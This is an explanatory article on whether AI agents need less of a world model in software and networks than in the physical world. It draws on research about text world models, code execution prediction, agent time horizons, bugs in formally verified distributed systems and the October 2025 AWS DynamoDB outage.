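# Whether software and networks demand less world modeling than the physical world

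## World models and the claim about digital environments

In artificial intelligence, a world model is any part of an agent that predicts the next state of its environment from the current state and an action. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of outside reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting on them. Early AI programs used handmade models to answer questions about blocks on a table, but the approach did not scale to more realistic settings. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on it, arguing that "the world is its own best model". Deep learning brought the idea back. Researchers now disagree about whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, contain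 a world model, and about which jobs require one. One position is that an agent needs much less of a world model in software and computer networks than in a kitchen or on a road.

### States, actions and what an agent cannot see

The state of an environment is everything about it that affects what happens next. An action is something the agent does to the environment, and an observation is what the agent sees afterwards. The transition function gives the probability of each next state for every current state and action.

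The state of a file system is every file, its contents, the folder it is in, and who may change what. If an agent issues a command to delete a file and its account has permission, the next state is the old one minus that file. Without permission, the state stays the same. The observation is whatever text the command returns, which may be a one-line error or nothing. The agent's world model is whatever leads it to expect, before it sends the command, that the file will disappear, and perhaps that a program reading it every night will fail tonight.

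For a robot loading a dishwasher in a kitchen, the state includes the position of every plate, how wet each one is and how full the dishwasher is. The action is a motor command that closes a gripper on a wet plate and lifts. The transition function spreads probability over many next states: the plate may rise cleanly, turn in the grip, or slip and knock over a glass. The observation is a camera image and perhaps a force reading. With a good world model, the robot would expect the slip and grip harder. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, likes this example. In a September 2026 keynote, which appears in Chinese as 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, he pointed out that a ten-year-old can clear a table and load a dishwasher almost without being taught, and that nobody has built an AI that can do the same.

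The transition function belongs to the environment and the world model belongs to the agent, so only the world model can be wrong. One possible source of error is missing information, because neither agent sees the whole state. The file agent may not know about the nightly program, and the robot cannot see the crack on the underside of the plate. Facts that affect what happens next but that the agent cannot see directly make up the hidden state. An agent that sees only part of the state acts under partial observability.

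The standard mathematical treatment is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) set out for AI researchers. A POMDP consists of states, actions, a transition function, rewards, possible observations, and a rule for how likely each observation is in each state. Since the agent cannot observe the state directly, it keeps a belief state, which assigns a probability to every state the environment might be in, given what the agent has seen and done.

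Their small example shows how a belief state changes. An agent stands in a row of four cells. The third cell is the goal, and the other three look identical. When the agent tries to step east, it moves east with probability 0.9 and west with probability 0.1, and a step into a wall leaves it where it was. At the start, it gives each of the three ordinary cells a probability of one third. It steps east and does not see the goal. For each cell, it adds up the probabilities of all the ways it could have got there, then sets the goal's probability to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. The first cell now has a probability of 0.10, and the second and fourth have 0.45 each. After another step east without seeing the goal, the fourth cell's probability rises to 0.736. The agent has worked out roughly where it is without observing its position, but it can do this calculation only because it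 already knows the transition function.

This formalism applies to digital environments as well as physical ones. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, by Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, begins with the remark that agents in real environments, "whether physical or virtual", rarely have complete information. A company's network is a good example of a virtual environment, and describing it requires a few terms. A host is any computer or other device attached to the network. A subnet is a group of hosts that share a range of addresses, usually with equipment at its edge that can filter traffic to and from other groups. A credential is anything that proves an identity to a system, such as a password or a cryptographic key. Lateral movement is an intruder's movement from one host to others in the same network. A penetration test is an attempt to break into a system,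 with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. A cyber range is a simulated network built for training or testing attackers and defenders. For an intruder who has just reached one host, the hidden state includes what the other subnets contain, which credentials still work, and whether anyone has noticed the intrusion.

### The claim, and LeCun's part in it

The strongest form of the claim is that an agent in software acts only by writing symbols and learns only by reading them. The rules connecting the two are also symbols, because programmers wrote them as code. A wrong guess wastes a second and produces an error message. A language model has trained on an enormous quantity of this material, so continuing a sequence of symbols, which it does best, is already most of what the task requires. None of this applies to handling a wet plate. On this view, an agent could run computer systems,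 repair them or break into them with great skill and have no idea how a plate falls.

Much of the argument comes from LeCun, who chairs AMI Labs, a company he founded to build world models. In an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, whose investment fund backs AMI Labs, he granted that language models work in coding and mathematics, because there "the mere manipulation of symbols is actually kind of the substrate of reasoning". In other domains he sees a basic defect, because acting intelligently requires predicting the consequences of one's actions, and language models, he told Gamble, are "completely incapable of doing this".

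LeCun illustrated the difficulty of the physical world with a pen balanced on a hand. Anyone can predict that the pen will fall when released, but nobody can predict which way, let alone the value of every pixel in the next frame of a video. He spent about ten years, by his own account mostly failing, on systems that tried to predict video at that level of detail. He argues that a system trained to predict what is unpredictable learns badly. His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture, first turns the input into an abstract representation that leaves out the unpredictable details, then makes its predictions there. The pen differs from the deleted file, whose next state an observer with full knowledge could predict to the last byte. But even a crude prediction about the pen can be useful, since knowing that it will drop is enough to decide whether to let go.

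LeCun says that software agents need prediction too. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, reported that LeCun, speaking in Seoul that October, described coding and mathematics as predictable sequences that suit language models. He then said that any system that acts "in the real world or the digital world" must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions. These statements are consistent if writing code differs from operating a system. A program or a proof is entirely text and can be checked before anything depends on it, whereas a command on a live server changes something outside the text. Success at coding is therefore weaker evidence about network intrusion than the strong claim requires.

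But his phrase "completely incapable" is hard to accept without qualification. Researchers have trained language models to predict how web pages respond to clicks, and others have proved that, under certain assumptions, any sufficiently general agent must contain a world model.

The risk from AI agents depends heavily on how far the limitation reaches. If the lack of a world model held agents back everywhere, it would limit the harm they could do everywhere. If it holds them back only where physics is involved, a robot's failure with a dishwasher doesn't show that a bank's servers are safe, and agents have already completed intrusions in tests. Jo (2026), in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*, reported that LeCun rejects fears of uncontrollable AI and thinks better safeguards can contain the cyber risks. According to the Chinese financial site 金融界, in *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型*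 (2026), he attributed recent AI-related attacks on Korean financial firms to companies' lack of security expertise and to holes in sandboxes, which are meant to confine software, and he thought AI might favor defenders in the long run. The Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reported that he called an AI takeover science fiction because current systems mostly replay what people already know. But he made an exception for mathematics and software development, and the cyber risks involve software. In a lecture that April, described in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that almost no current agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that this "might be dangerous". Such an agent could do damage by accident as well as on instruction.

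### How digital rules differ from physical ones

Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the fullest comparison of digital and physical environments in *Agentic World Modeling*, an April survey of more than 400 works. They sort environments by the laws a correct prediction must respect, whether physical, digital, social or scientific. They define digital environments by transitions that are "both specifiable and verifiable", meaning that someone can state the rule exactly and anyone can run the program and compare the result with the prediction. The table compares their descriptions of digital and physical environments.

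| | Physical | Digital |
|---|---|---|
| What constrains the next state | Gravity, friction, contact, the reach of a joint | Program code, interface contracts, permissions, network protocols |
| Form of the state | Continuous quantities | Structured data, such as page elements and permissions |
| How to check a prediction | Compare it with a physics engine or an analytic model | Run the program |
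| Common failures of a learned simulator | Unstable contacts, gradual drift | Losing the link between a description and the thing on screen; races, where the result depends on which process finishes first |

Software and the physical world differ less than the strong claim requires. Physics also has exact rules, and Chu and colleagues treat checkable predictions as a distinguishing feature of the physical regime. Software's advantage is that one can check a prediction by running the software itself, whereas a physics engine only approximates a physical setting such as a kitchen.

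They also say that digital transitions, though largely deterministic, branch heavily through error codes, permission checks and edge cases. A sequence of ten commands that can each end in three ways has 59,049 possible paths. An agent can predict which path a sequence will take only if it knows the facts that decide each branch, and often it does not. The survey notes that an agent's call to an outside tool or database changes state that the agent cannot observe. Even when the result of a permission check is fixed, an agent that does not know who owns the file has to guess it.

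Real environments also mix these kinds of law. How a network guarded by people behaves depends on program code and, in part, on what the guards believe and intend. The guards' influence falls under the survey's social laws, and nobody has written a specification for it.

### Three premises and three meanings

The strong claim combines three premises about software: text can capture the state, the rules have a formal specification, and feedback is quick. Some can hold without the others. In chess by post, the position fits on a card and the rules are exact, but a reply takes days. An online market reports prices as text within milliseconds, but no specification covers what the other traders will do. Feedback can also be quick in the physical world. A robot that drops a plate detects the error in about half a second, but it cannot restore the plate. Some of the benefit attributed to fast feedback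 in software therefore comes from being able to undo a mistake or make it on a copy, and software in live use does not always allow either.

"Demands less world modeling" is ambiguous too. It could mean that an agent can succeed with a less accurate model. In that sense, software is often more demanding than the physical world, because one wrong character in a file path makes a command fail, while a gripper can be a few millimeters off and still hold a plate. The accuracy a task requires also depends on how much conditions differ from familiar ones. Quanta Magazine describes work at Harvard and MIT in which a language model learned to give nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan without learning a coherent map. Its performance collapsed when the researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random. The task was entirely symbolic, and a patchwork of rules of thumb was enough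 for it only while the streets stayed the same.

The claim could also mean that a world model of software is easier to learn, and a calculation LeCun gave Gamble supports this. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves have delivered on the order of 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model. LeCun thinks text can never make up for that experience. The same text is much better training data for software, because it contains the code and error messages themselves and not just descriptions of them. Chu and colleagues report mixed results. One system, SWE-World, learned to predict what would happen when code ran, and researchers used its predictions in place of real execution. With its help, a mid-sized coding model went from solving 6.2% to 52.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real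 software bugs. But ordinary language models were poor at predicting the next page of a website without specific training, and one open-web simulator took more than a million recorded sequences of interaction to train.

The remaining reading is that records and trials can replace more of the world model in software than in the physical world. An agent that has forgotten what a folder contains can list it, and one that is unsure whether a change works can run the tests. Brooks gave similar advice about robots, to consult the world instead of a picture of it, so the physical world allows some of this too. If software allows more, it could require a very exact model and still be easy to work in, because an agent that could not have guessed an exact path can print it with one command. The substitution stops working where a trial does lasting damage or alerts someone, as when an intruder's failed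 login is visible to a network's defenders.

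## How much of a software environment text can capture

People ran computers by typing commands and reading the replies long before language models existed. Programs, configuration files and logs are text too, because people have to read and edit them. A language model working on a server therefore gets much the same material as a human administrator, and gets it as text, the form it was trained on. If a language model controls a robot that is picking up a wet plate, something must first describe the plate in words, and the description leaves out most of what matters for gripping it.

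*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a text world model as a world model whose predictions are text. The output might be a web page, terminal output or a message from another program. Some models write out the whole next state. Others, especially those for the web, predict only what changes, because a page can run to thousands of words and a click usually alters a few elements. Only the output has to be text, so the environment can be anything, including a physical place such as a kitchen. A model can therefore be very good at predicting descriptions of an environment and still miss whatever the descriptions omit.

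### What the text leaves out

Deleting a file usually prints nothing, so an agent has to infer the change and remember it until something tries to open the file. Other parts of the state appear as text only if someone asks for them. For example, how busy a machine is can decide whether a request fails. When two programs race to update the same record, the log may look the same whichever wins. An ordinary terminal session also doesn't show a program's memory, a window covering a button, or an unwritten business rule that alters a record overnight.

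*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a text world model from Alibaba's Qwen team and a benchmark whose scoring rules take these gaps into account. A prediction must match exactly where the result is fixed, as with a calculation or a file the agent has already read. It only has to be plausible for things that were there before the agent started, such as the version of an installed compiler. Timestamps, process numbers and memory addresses need only the right format and range. These exemptions are reasonable, because no simulator could guess a process number, but they mean that a high score is not evidence that a model can predict timing or the contents of memory. The benchmark also represents screens as text, using structured lists of buttons, fields and labels.

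### How well language models predict the next state

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models could predict the next reply from five text environments. They recorded GPT-4o acting in three text games and a simulated online shop, collecting 40,000 sequences of actions and replies for each game and 70,000 for the shop. For the fifth environment, calls to outside tools, they used 160,000 existing examples. They then trained two small open models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on this data and compared them with larger models that had seen only three examples. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real reply exactly.

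| Environment | What the agent deals with | Best large model, three examples | Trained 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household objects, described in text | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld | Science experiments, described in text | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | Text adventure games | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | An online shop | 66.1% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | Calls to outside tools | 0.0% | 48.9% |

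Exact matching understates the trained model's accuracy on the last of these, where replies can take almost any form. The model scored 79% there on a looser measure of shared words. Exact matching also understates accuracy on TextWorld, where several wordings can describe the same state.

The environments about physical things were the easier ones to predict. A small model predicted ALFWorld, which is about moving objects around a house, with 99.9% accuracy, while the shop and the tools, which are ordinary software, were much harder. ALFWorld is a small program with a limited set of objects and rules, and about 20,000 recorded sequences were enough to learn it. Accuracy on the outside tools was still rising at 160,000. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, but not in the other three environments, the researchers also gave the model a full description of the starting state, including facts the agent could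 not see, so some of the 99.9% comes from removing the hidden state.

Small errors can add up over a long task. To measure this, the researchers let an agent work inside the simulated environment and then replayed its actions in the real one. They divided the success rate of the replays by the agent's success rate when it worked directly in the real environment. With the 7-billion-parameter model as simulator, the average ratio was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld, but 0.67 in the shop. When they started the shop simulation from real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. The model had evidently learned how the shop worked but could not reproduce what it had in stock.

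These predictions helped agents modestly. In WebShop, a purchase is final and ends the task, so the researchers let agents use the world model to predict the outcome before buying. With up to 50 such checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 36.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 61% to 65% with up to four checks, but only to 62% with up to 50. Agents could also learn from simulated runs. In SciWorld, an agent trained on 1,000 successful simulated runs did as well as one trained on 1,000 real ones.

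A model without this training can simulate an environment convincingly but wrongly. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the replay test with a language model that had only a description of ALFWorld and the history so far. The agent solved 93% of tasks in the real environment and 97% in the simulation, but when the researchers replayed the simulated actions in the real environment, 3% succeeded. In one run the agent typed a "put" command, which ALFWorld does not support because its command for this is "move". The simulator reported that the object had moved, as it plausibly would in a house, and everything afterwards was consistent with that. The real program would have done nothing.

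Long and colleagues then gave the simulator a running record of the current state and notes compiled from 40 recorded runs. The agent's success rate fell to 88% inside the simulation and rose to 85% on replay. The language model had not changed, so the notes and the state record had supplied what it lacked.

### Qwen-AgentWorld

The Qwen team tried to build one world model for many kinds of software. *Qwen-AgentWorld* covers terminals, software engineering, web search, tool calls, Android phones, websites and desktop operating systems. Its training drew on more than 10 million recorded interaction sequences. The model first learned to continue these recordings, then learned to reason in words before each prediction. The last stage was reinforcement learning, with rewards based mostly on another model's grades.

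The team's benchmark has 2,170 prediction tasks, each paired with what the real environment returned. GPT-5.2 compares each prediction with the real result and grades it from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. The average grade is converted to a scale of 0 to 100, so the score is not the percentage of predictions that were right. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 58.71, against 58.25 for GPT-5.4 and 54.74 for the Qwen model it was built from. On a separate set of pass-or-fail checks run by a program, it passed 67.12% and GPT-5.4 passed 72.93%. Specialized training brought an open model roughly level with the best general models, though which one scored higher depended on the measure.

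The kind of environment mattered more than the choice between these two. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 68.49 on software engineering but only 37.82 on web search, which was still the best search score of any model. Search results depend on what is on the web that day, which a model can't work out from skill with code. Newer general models have not done much better. Long and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-sol on parts of the same benchmark, and it scored 55.76 on terminals and 65.87 on software engineering, compared with 53.69 and 66.29 for GPT-5.4. The newer model's terminal score rose to 65.42 when it was given notes from 20 recorded terminal sessions and a running record of the state.

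Zuo and colleagues also tested whether learning to predict makes a model a better agent. They trained a smaller model to predict single replies, with no practice at carrying out tasks. Its success rate then rose from 33.25% to 39.55% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line problems, and from 64.47% to 67.86% on SWE-bench Verified. The agent sometimes wrote down what it expected before acting, and the share of those expectations that proved correct rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. That accuracy is hard to reconcile with LeCun's "completely incapable", though it covers only the steps where the agent chose to make a prediction.

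One task was to set up a mailing list on a mail server that kept rejecting messages because it did not recognize the list's address. Before the training, the model predicted that a new routing rule would solve the problem, and it tried variations until time ran out. Afterwards, it predicted that the server would check whether the recipient existed before consulting any routing rule. It added the list's addresses to the table of known recipients, and the messages went through. The order of those checks is part of how that environment works, just as friction is part of how a kitchen works.

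Knowing such rules is of limited use without the facts they apply to. When the team trained a tool-using agent in a plain simulation, its score on a test of real software tools fell from 32.4 to 31.5. The score rose to 36.1 when the team gave the simulator a summary of the hidden state, such as database contents and permissions, and instructions for how to respond at each step. Because the team added both at once, the result does not show how much of the gain came from the hidden state.

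### A model trained on running programs

Source code only implies what a program does when it runs. In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) tried to teach this behavior directly to a 32-billion-parameter model called Code World Model. The team ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the values of the local variables at each step. The training text alternates between snapshots of these variables and the line of code that runs next, and the model learns to continue this record. The team also trained it on 3 million recordings of agents fixing bugs and adding missing functions in real software projects, including failed attempts.

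One of the paper's examples is a function that takes two numbers, *a* and *b*. It sets *y* to *a*, then loops *b* times, with *i* counting up from 0. Each time, it adds *y* × *i* to *y*. It then returns *y*. The record for *a* = 1 and *b* = 3 follows.

| Line that runs | What changes |
|---|---|
| Call the function | *a* = 1, *b* = 3 |
| Set *y* to *a* | *y* = 1 |
| Start the loop | *i* = 0 |
| Add *y* × *i* to *y* | 1 + 1 × 0, so *y* stays 1 |
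| Next round | *i* = 1 |
| Add *y* × *i* to *y* | 1 + 1 × 1, so *y* = 2 |
| Next round | *i* = 2 |
| Add *y* × *i* to *y* | 2 + 2 × 2, so *y* = 6 |
| Next round | None left, so the loop ends |
| Return *y* | The answer is 6 |

Each row is a prediction of the kind a transition function makes, with the variables as the state and the line of code as the action. To produce the record without running the program, the model must get each row right, because later rows depend on earlier ones. The record is also incomplete. The team left out global variables, which any part of a program can change, and effects outside the program, such as a file it writes or a message it sends. An agent operating a server is usually trying to produce those outside effects.

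The model scored 94.3% on CruxEval-O, a test of predicting what short Python functions return. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 65.8% of the problems when it generated several candidate fixes and submitted the best-ranked one. These were strong results for an open model of its size in September 2025.

*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) examines where a code world model's predictions fail. When the model had to write out the full record of a program's execution to reach its answer, it got 85.0% right on CruxEval-O and 91.4% on HumanEval, both sets of short programs. Some predictions failed because a loop that runs many times produces a record too long for the space allowed, even if every line in it is correct.

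Strings, the pieces of text a program handles, made up 46% of the correct outputs on CruxEval-O but 73% of the wrong predictions. To find out why, Rahmani chained simple operations together. The model made no errors on chains of five operations on numbers, lists and other non-text data, although there were only ten tests of each type. On chains of string operations, its accuracy fell from 75% for two operations to 25% for five. The likely cause is that language models process text in chunks of characters, called tokens, rather than letter by letter, and the same characters can fall into different tokens depending on their neighbors. A hyphen followed by a period is a single token on its own, but inside a longer string the two characters can become part of other tokens. The model then fails to find a separator that is in the string.

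A model can be fluent in code and still get individual characters wrong in a file path or password. This complicates the idea that software suits language models because it is made of text.

Rahmani also tested long programs that only shuffled the values of five variables. The model's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. Most errors began when it wrote down the wrong next command, which made every later state wrong as well. When Rahmani supplied the correct command at each step, the model still got 90% of the final states right after 128 steps. This suggests that it could usually predict what each command would do but lost its place in the program. In live use, an agent chooses its own commands and the computer reports what happened, so this failure should matter less there than in pure simulation.

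### Screens as a test of the text premise

An agent that uses a computer through its screen works in an entirely digital environment, but it sees images rather than text. If text is what makes software easy for language models, they should do worse here. METR, an organization that measures how well AI systems work on their own, uses a measure called the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared nine benchmarks, with results up to about March 2025. The horizons were between 50 and 200 minutes or more in software, mathematics and science questions, and 40 to 100 times shorter in computer use.

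That seems to support the premise, but turning the screen into text did not close the gap. OSWorld, in which agents work from images of a desktop, attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Agents in WebArena, a set of website tasks, received the underlying structure of each page as text, and their horizon was also about 50 times shorter than in the other fields. These numbers are rough, because METR often had only an overall score for a benchmark and had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. But a fiftyfold difference is too large for that alone to explain.

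Agents have improved a great deal since then. In early 2025 computer use was advancing about as fast as software work, roughly two years behind it. A fiftyfold gap is between five and six doublings, so at one doubling every four months, computer-use agents would reach the early-2025 level of software agents in just under two years. If that pace held, agents in late 2026 can handle computer-use tasks of about an hour. OSWorld is a poor test of this because its tasks take people a median of only about 112 seconds, according to Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI*. Software agents have also improved in the meantime, and in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

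Predicting what a screen will show next looks easier than the old horizons suggest. In October 2026 tests by Long and colleagues, GPT-5.6-sol scored 62.80 on Android screens, 54.23 on web pages and 55.76 on terminals. It received all three as text, and the terminal had no clear advantage. These scores don't measure reading the image or hitting the right button, which may account for much of the remaining difficulty.

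### The comparison with physical prediction

The scores for text do not apply to video or robotics. An exact match is a sensible standard for a terminal's reply, but two recordings of a falling plate will never match in every pixel, even if the plate breaks both times. The near-perfect ALFWorld result is no substitute for a robotics test, because ALFWorld reduces picking up a plate to a sentence that is either true or false and leaves out grip, weight and wetness.

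Driving was the only physical activity in METR's comparison, measured by the performance of Tesla's self-driving software. That performance took about 20 months to double, compared with two to six months for the software and reasoning benchmarks. This fits the view that the physical world is harder, but it is weak evidence about world models, because METR used a different method for driving and a car can fail by misreading the road or by steering badly after predicting correctly. A fairer test would score physical and software tasks on equally coarse outcomes, such as whether a plate slipped and whether a command failed.

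## Specifications and how deployed software behaves

People write the rules of software, so an agent can in principle read them rather than learn them from experience. The most exact of these rules are formal specifications, which state in logic what a program should do. A programmer can prove that the program meets its specification, and a computer can check every step of the proof. If a specification described everything that happened when the program ran, an agent that had it would already know the transition function. But real specifications cover only a few chosen properties and assume that the rest of the machine works correctly.

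### What a specification fixes and what it assumes

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. Its developers have proved that its C code does what its specification requires, and for some processors they have extended the proof to the binary code that the machine runs. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what they took for granted. On ARM processors, the list includes about 340 lines of handwritten assembly code. It also includes some 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel up, and the hardware itself, which must work as the formal model predicts. Devices that write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in the model, and the developers know that timing is not one of them. If a cosmic ray changes a bit of memory, the proof no longer applies.

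The developers do not regard these assumptions as defects, because a short list is much easier to check than thousands of lines of code. But the list applies only to a particular setup. The seL4 project warns that some proved properties hold only on certain processors and configurations, and that users may expect behavior that no proof covers. An online shop built on a verified database would depend on far more, including third-party libraries, its own settings, how many customers arrive at once and what they type.

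A component can meet its specification while the system around it fails. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from Verdi, a system in which several servers keep copies of the same numbered log of requests. When a server returns after a crash, the leading server uses a short function to work out which entries the crashed server missed. The function takes the log, newest entry first, and the number of the returning server's last entry, and it should return every entry with a higher number. If the log holds entries 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 and the returning server's last entry is 2, the function should return 5, 4 and 3.

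The function looks at the first entry. If the entry's number is high enough, the function keeps it and calls itself on the rest of the log. Otherwise it stops. The call that handles entry 5 cannot finish until the call for entry 4 has finished, and that one waits for entry 3. Each unfinished call uses a little of the stack, a limited area of memory. Three missing entries need almost none of it, but when a server had missed more than 500,000, the stack overflowed and the leader crashed. The function's logic was correct, and so was the proof, but the proof did not cover memory use. The returning server could then crash the next leader in the same way, and eventually the whole service.

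### Where the bugs in verified systems lay

The stack overflow was one of 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system runs on several machines that have to stay consistent with each other, which is hard to program. The researchers read the code, tested it under bad network and disk conditions, and spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols, the rules the servers use to coordinate.

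| Where the bug lay | Bugs | An example |
|---|---|---|
| The protocols | 0 | None found |
| The shim layer, which connects the proved code to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | After a temporary error in opening a file, a server concluded that the file did not exist and answered as if earlier requests had never happened |
| The verification tools | 3 | When the program that checks proofs crashed, a build tool reported that the code had passed |
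| The specifications | 2 | A specification did not require a server to carry out each request only once |

The stack overflow is among the 11 because the researchers attributed it to the conditions the code ran in, not to its logic. They demonstrated the last bug in the table by changing seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer discarded duplicate requests. The altered program still passed verification. If the request were a payment, a customer could pay twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because they did not understand the guarantee to include carrying out each request only once.

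The researchers also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems in real use and found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. The totals are not comparable, because those systems have many more features and users. Three research prototypes are also a small sample. Still, finding no protocol bugs in them after such a long search is good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied. The bugs they did have were mostly at the boundary between proved and unproved code, in components of a few hundred lines.

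A world model based only on the proved protocol would therefore be accurate only while the network met the proof's assumptions. Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can deliver the same packet twice. When that happened, a server could apply an old update again and overwrite a newer one, so an agent relying on the protocol could be wrong about what the database contained.

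### Behavior that nobody promised

Software also does many things that its documentation doesn't promise, and other programs come to rely on them. Engineers at Google call this Hyrum's law, after their colleague Hyrum Wright. With enough users of an interface (the set of requests a program accepts from other programs), "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody".

Many programming languages store a collection, such as five names of fruit and vegetables, without guaranteeing the order in which the names come out. If they come out in the same order every time, someone will write a program that depends on that order. Some languages now deliberately shuffle the order to prevent this. Programmers have used the shuffling as an inefficient source of random numbers, so removing it would break their programs too.

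An agent can therefore make a change that the specification allows and break a program it has never seen. To predict the break, it would have to know who uses the interface and what behavior they rely on. It can learn some of this by searching its own company's code, but it usually can't search the code of the company's customers.

Records of how machines are set up also become inaccurate. Suppose a company installs ten servers from the same written instructions. In March an engineer raises a memory limit on one of them by hand during an emergency. In May an update fails on two others because their disks are full. The instructions still describe ten identical servers, but there are now three kinds. Engineers call this divergence configuration drift. Operators' understanding of their systems goes out of date in much the same way.

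In *No Silver Bullet*, Frederick Brooks (1986) explained why software changes so much after release. People find new uses for successful software, it outlives the machines it was written for, and it is easy to change. People don't rebuild a bridge when a new kind of truck comes out. An agent usually benefits from software being easy to edit, but this also means that a month-old description of a program may be wrong.

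Configuration drift is a much bigger problem for an agent that trusts the documentation than for one that checks the servers. The agent can usually look up a server's memory limit and installed versions in a second. The danger is greatest when the agent tests a change on one server and assumes the others are the same.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Late on October 19, 2025, customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, could no longer make new connections to DynamoDB, one of its main databases, in Northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to the automation that maintained the database's entry in DNS, the directory that turns names into the numerical addresses computers use.

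One program, the Planner, regularly wrote a new plan listing the addresses to publish. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, applied the plans, so that the work could continue if one copy failed. Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one in force. After finishing, it deleted plans much older than the one it had just applied. That night, one Enactor was running unusually late. The table shows what happened, with invented plan numbers.

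| Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | DynamoDB's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that plan 10 is newer than plan 9 | | Plan 9 |
| Retries updates to other entries | Applies plan 50 | Plan 50 |
| Reaches DynamoDB's entry and applies plan 10 | Starts deleting old plans | Plan 10 |
| | Deletes plan 10 because it is so old | Empty |

The slow Enactor's check was correct when it ran but out of date by the time it mattered. Deleting the active plan also left every Enactor unable to apply another one, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They identified the problem within 50 minutes and restored the directory information by 2:25 a.m.

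The problem then spread through EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. EC2's management software keeps a lease on each physical server. It has to renew each lease every few minutes, which requires DynamoDB, so many leases lapsed during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew so many at once that attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this, and at 4:14 a.m. they limited the incoming work and began restarting selected machines to clear their queues.

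New virtual machines could start again about an hour later, but some started before their network settings had arrived. A system that checks the health of network equipment put these machines into service too early, and its checks then failed even where the equipment was healthy. It removed the equipment after a failed check and put it back when the next check succeeded. These repeated changes overloaded the checking system, which triggered the automatic removal of more capacity. Engineers turned off that automatic response at 9:36 a.m., and the disruption ended at 2:20 p.m., more than 14 hours after it began.

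AWS calls the first failure a latent defect, so not every part can be called correct. But checking for a newer plan, deleting old ones, retrying failed work and removing unhealthy equipment are all sensible rules. Together they produced the outage when there was a particular delay and an unusually large backlog. Someone who had read all the code could have seen that the delay was possible, but to predict the failure that night, they would also have needed to know that one Enactor was running late. A proof covering all the Enactors at once might have exposed the latent defect. The EC2 failure was harder to foresee from the rules alone, because a renewal process that works for a few lapsed leases can fail for a great many.

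### Whether software is harder to model than nature

In the 1980s, several prominent computer scientists argued that software is harder to understand than the physical things engineers build. Parnas made this argument in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), after resigning from a panel that advised the US government on computing for missile defense. He wrote that many physical devices behave continuously within their normal range, so a small change in input produces a small change in output. Software has a huge number of separate states with no such smooth connection between them. Computer hardware also has many states, but engineers build most of it from copies of small circuits that they can test completely. Software has little such repetition.

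*On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (Dijkstra, 1988) contrasts programs with everyday activities in which small changes have small effects. A violinist who puts a finger slightly in the wrong place plays slightly out of tune, and someone who tries a hammer on the smallest and largest nails can trust it with those in between. But changing a single bit in a program "can have the most drastic consequences", so two successful tests guarantee nothing about the cases between them.

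Brooks argued that much of software's complexity is arbitrary. A physicist can hope to find a few principles behind a complicated phenomenon, but a programmer connecting two systems often has to learn details that differ only because different people designed them. Brooks also argued that simplified models succeed in physics because the details they leave out are not essential, whereas in software the details often are. This makes it hard to extend LeCun's approach to the pen, which is to predict an abstract description and ignore the rest, to a file path, where every character matters.

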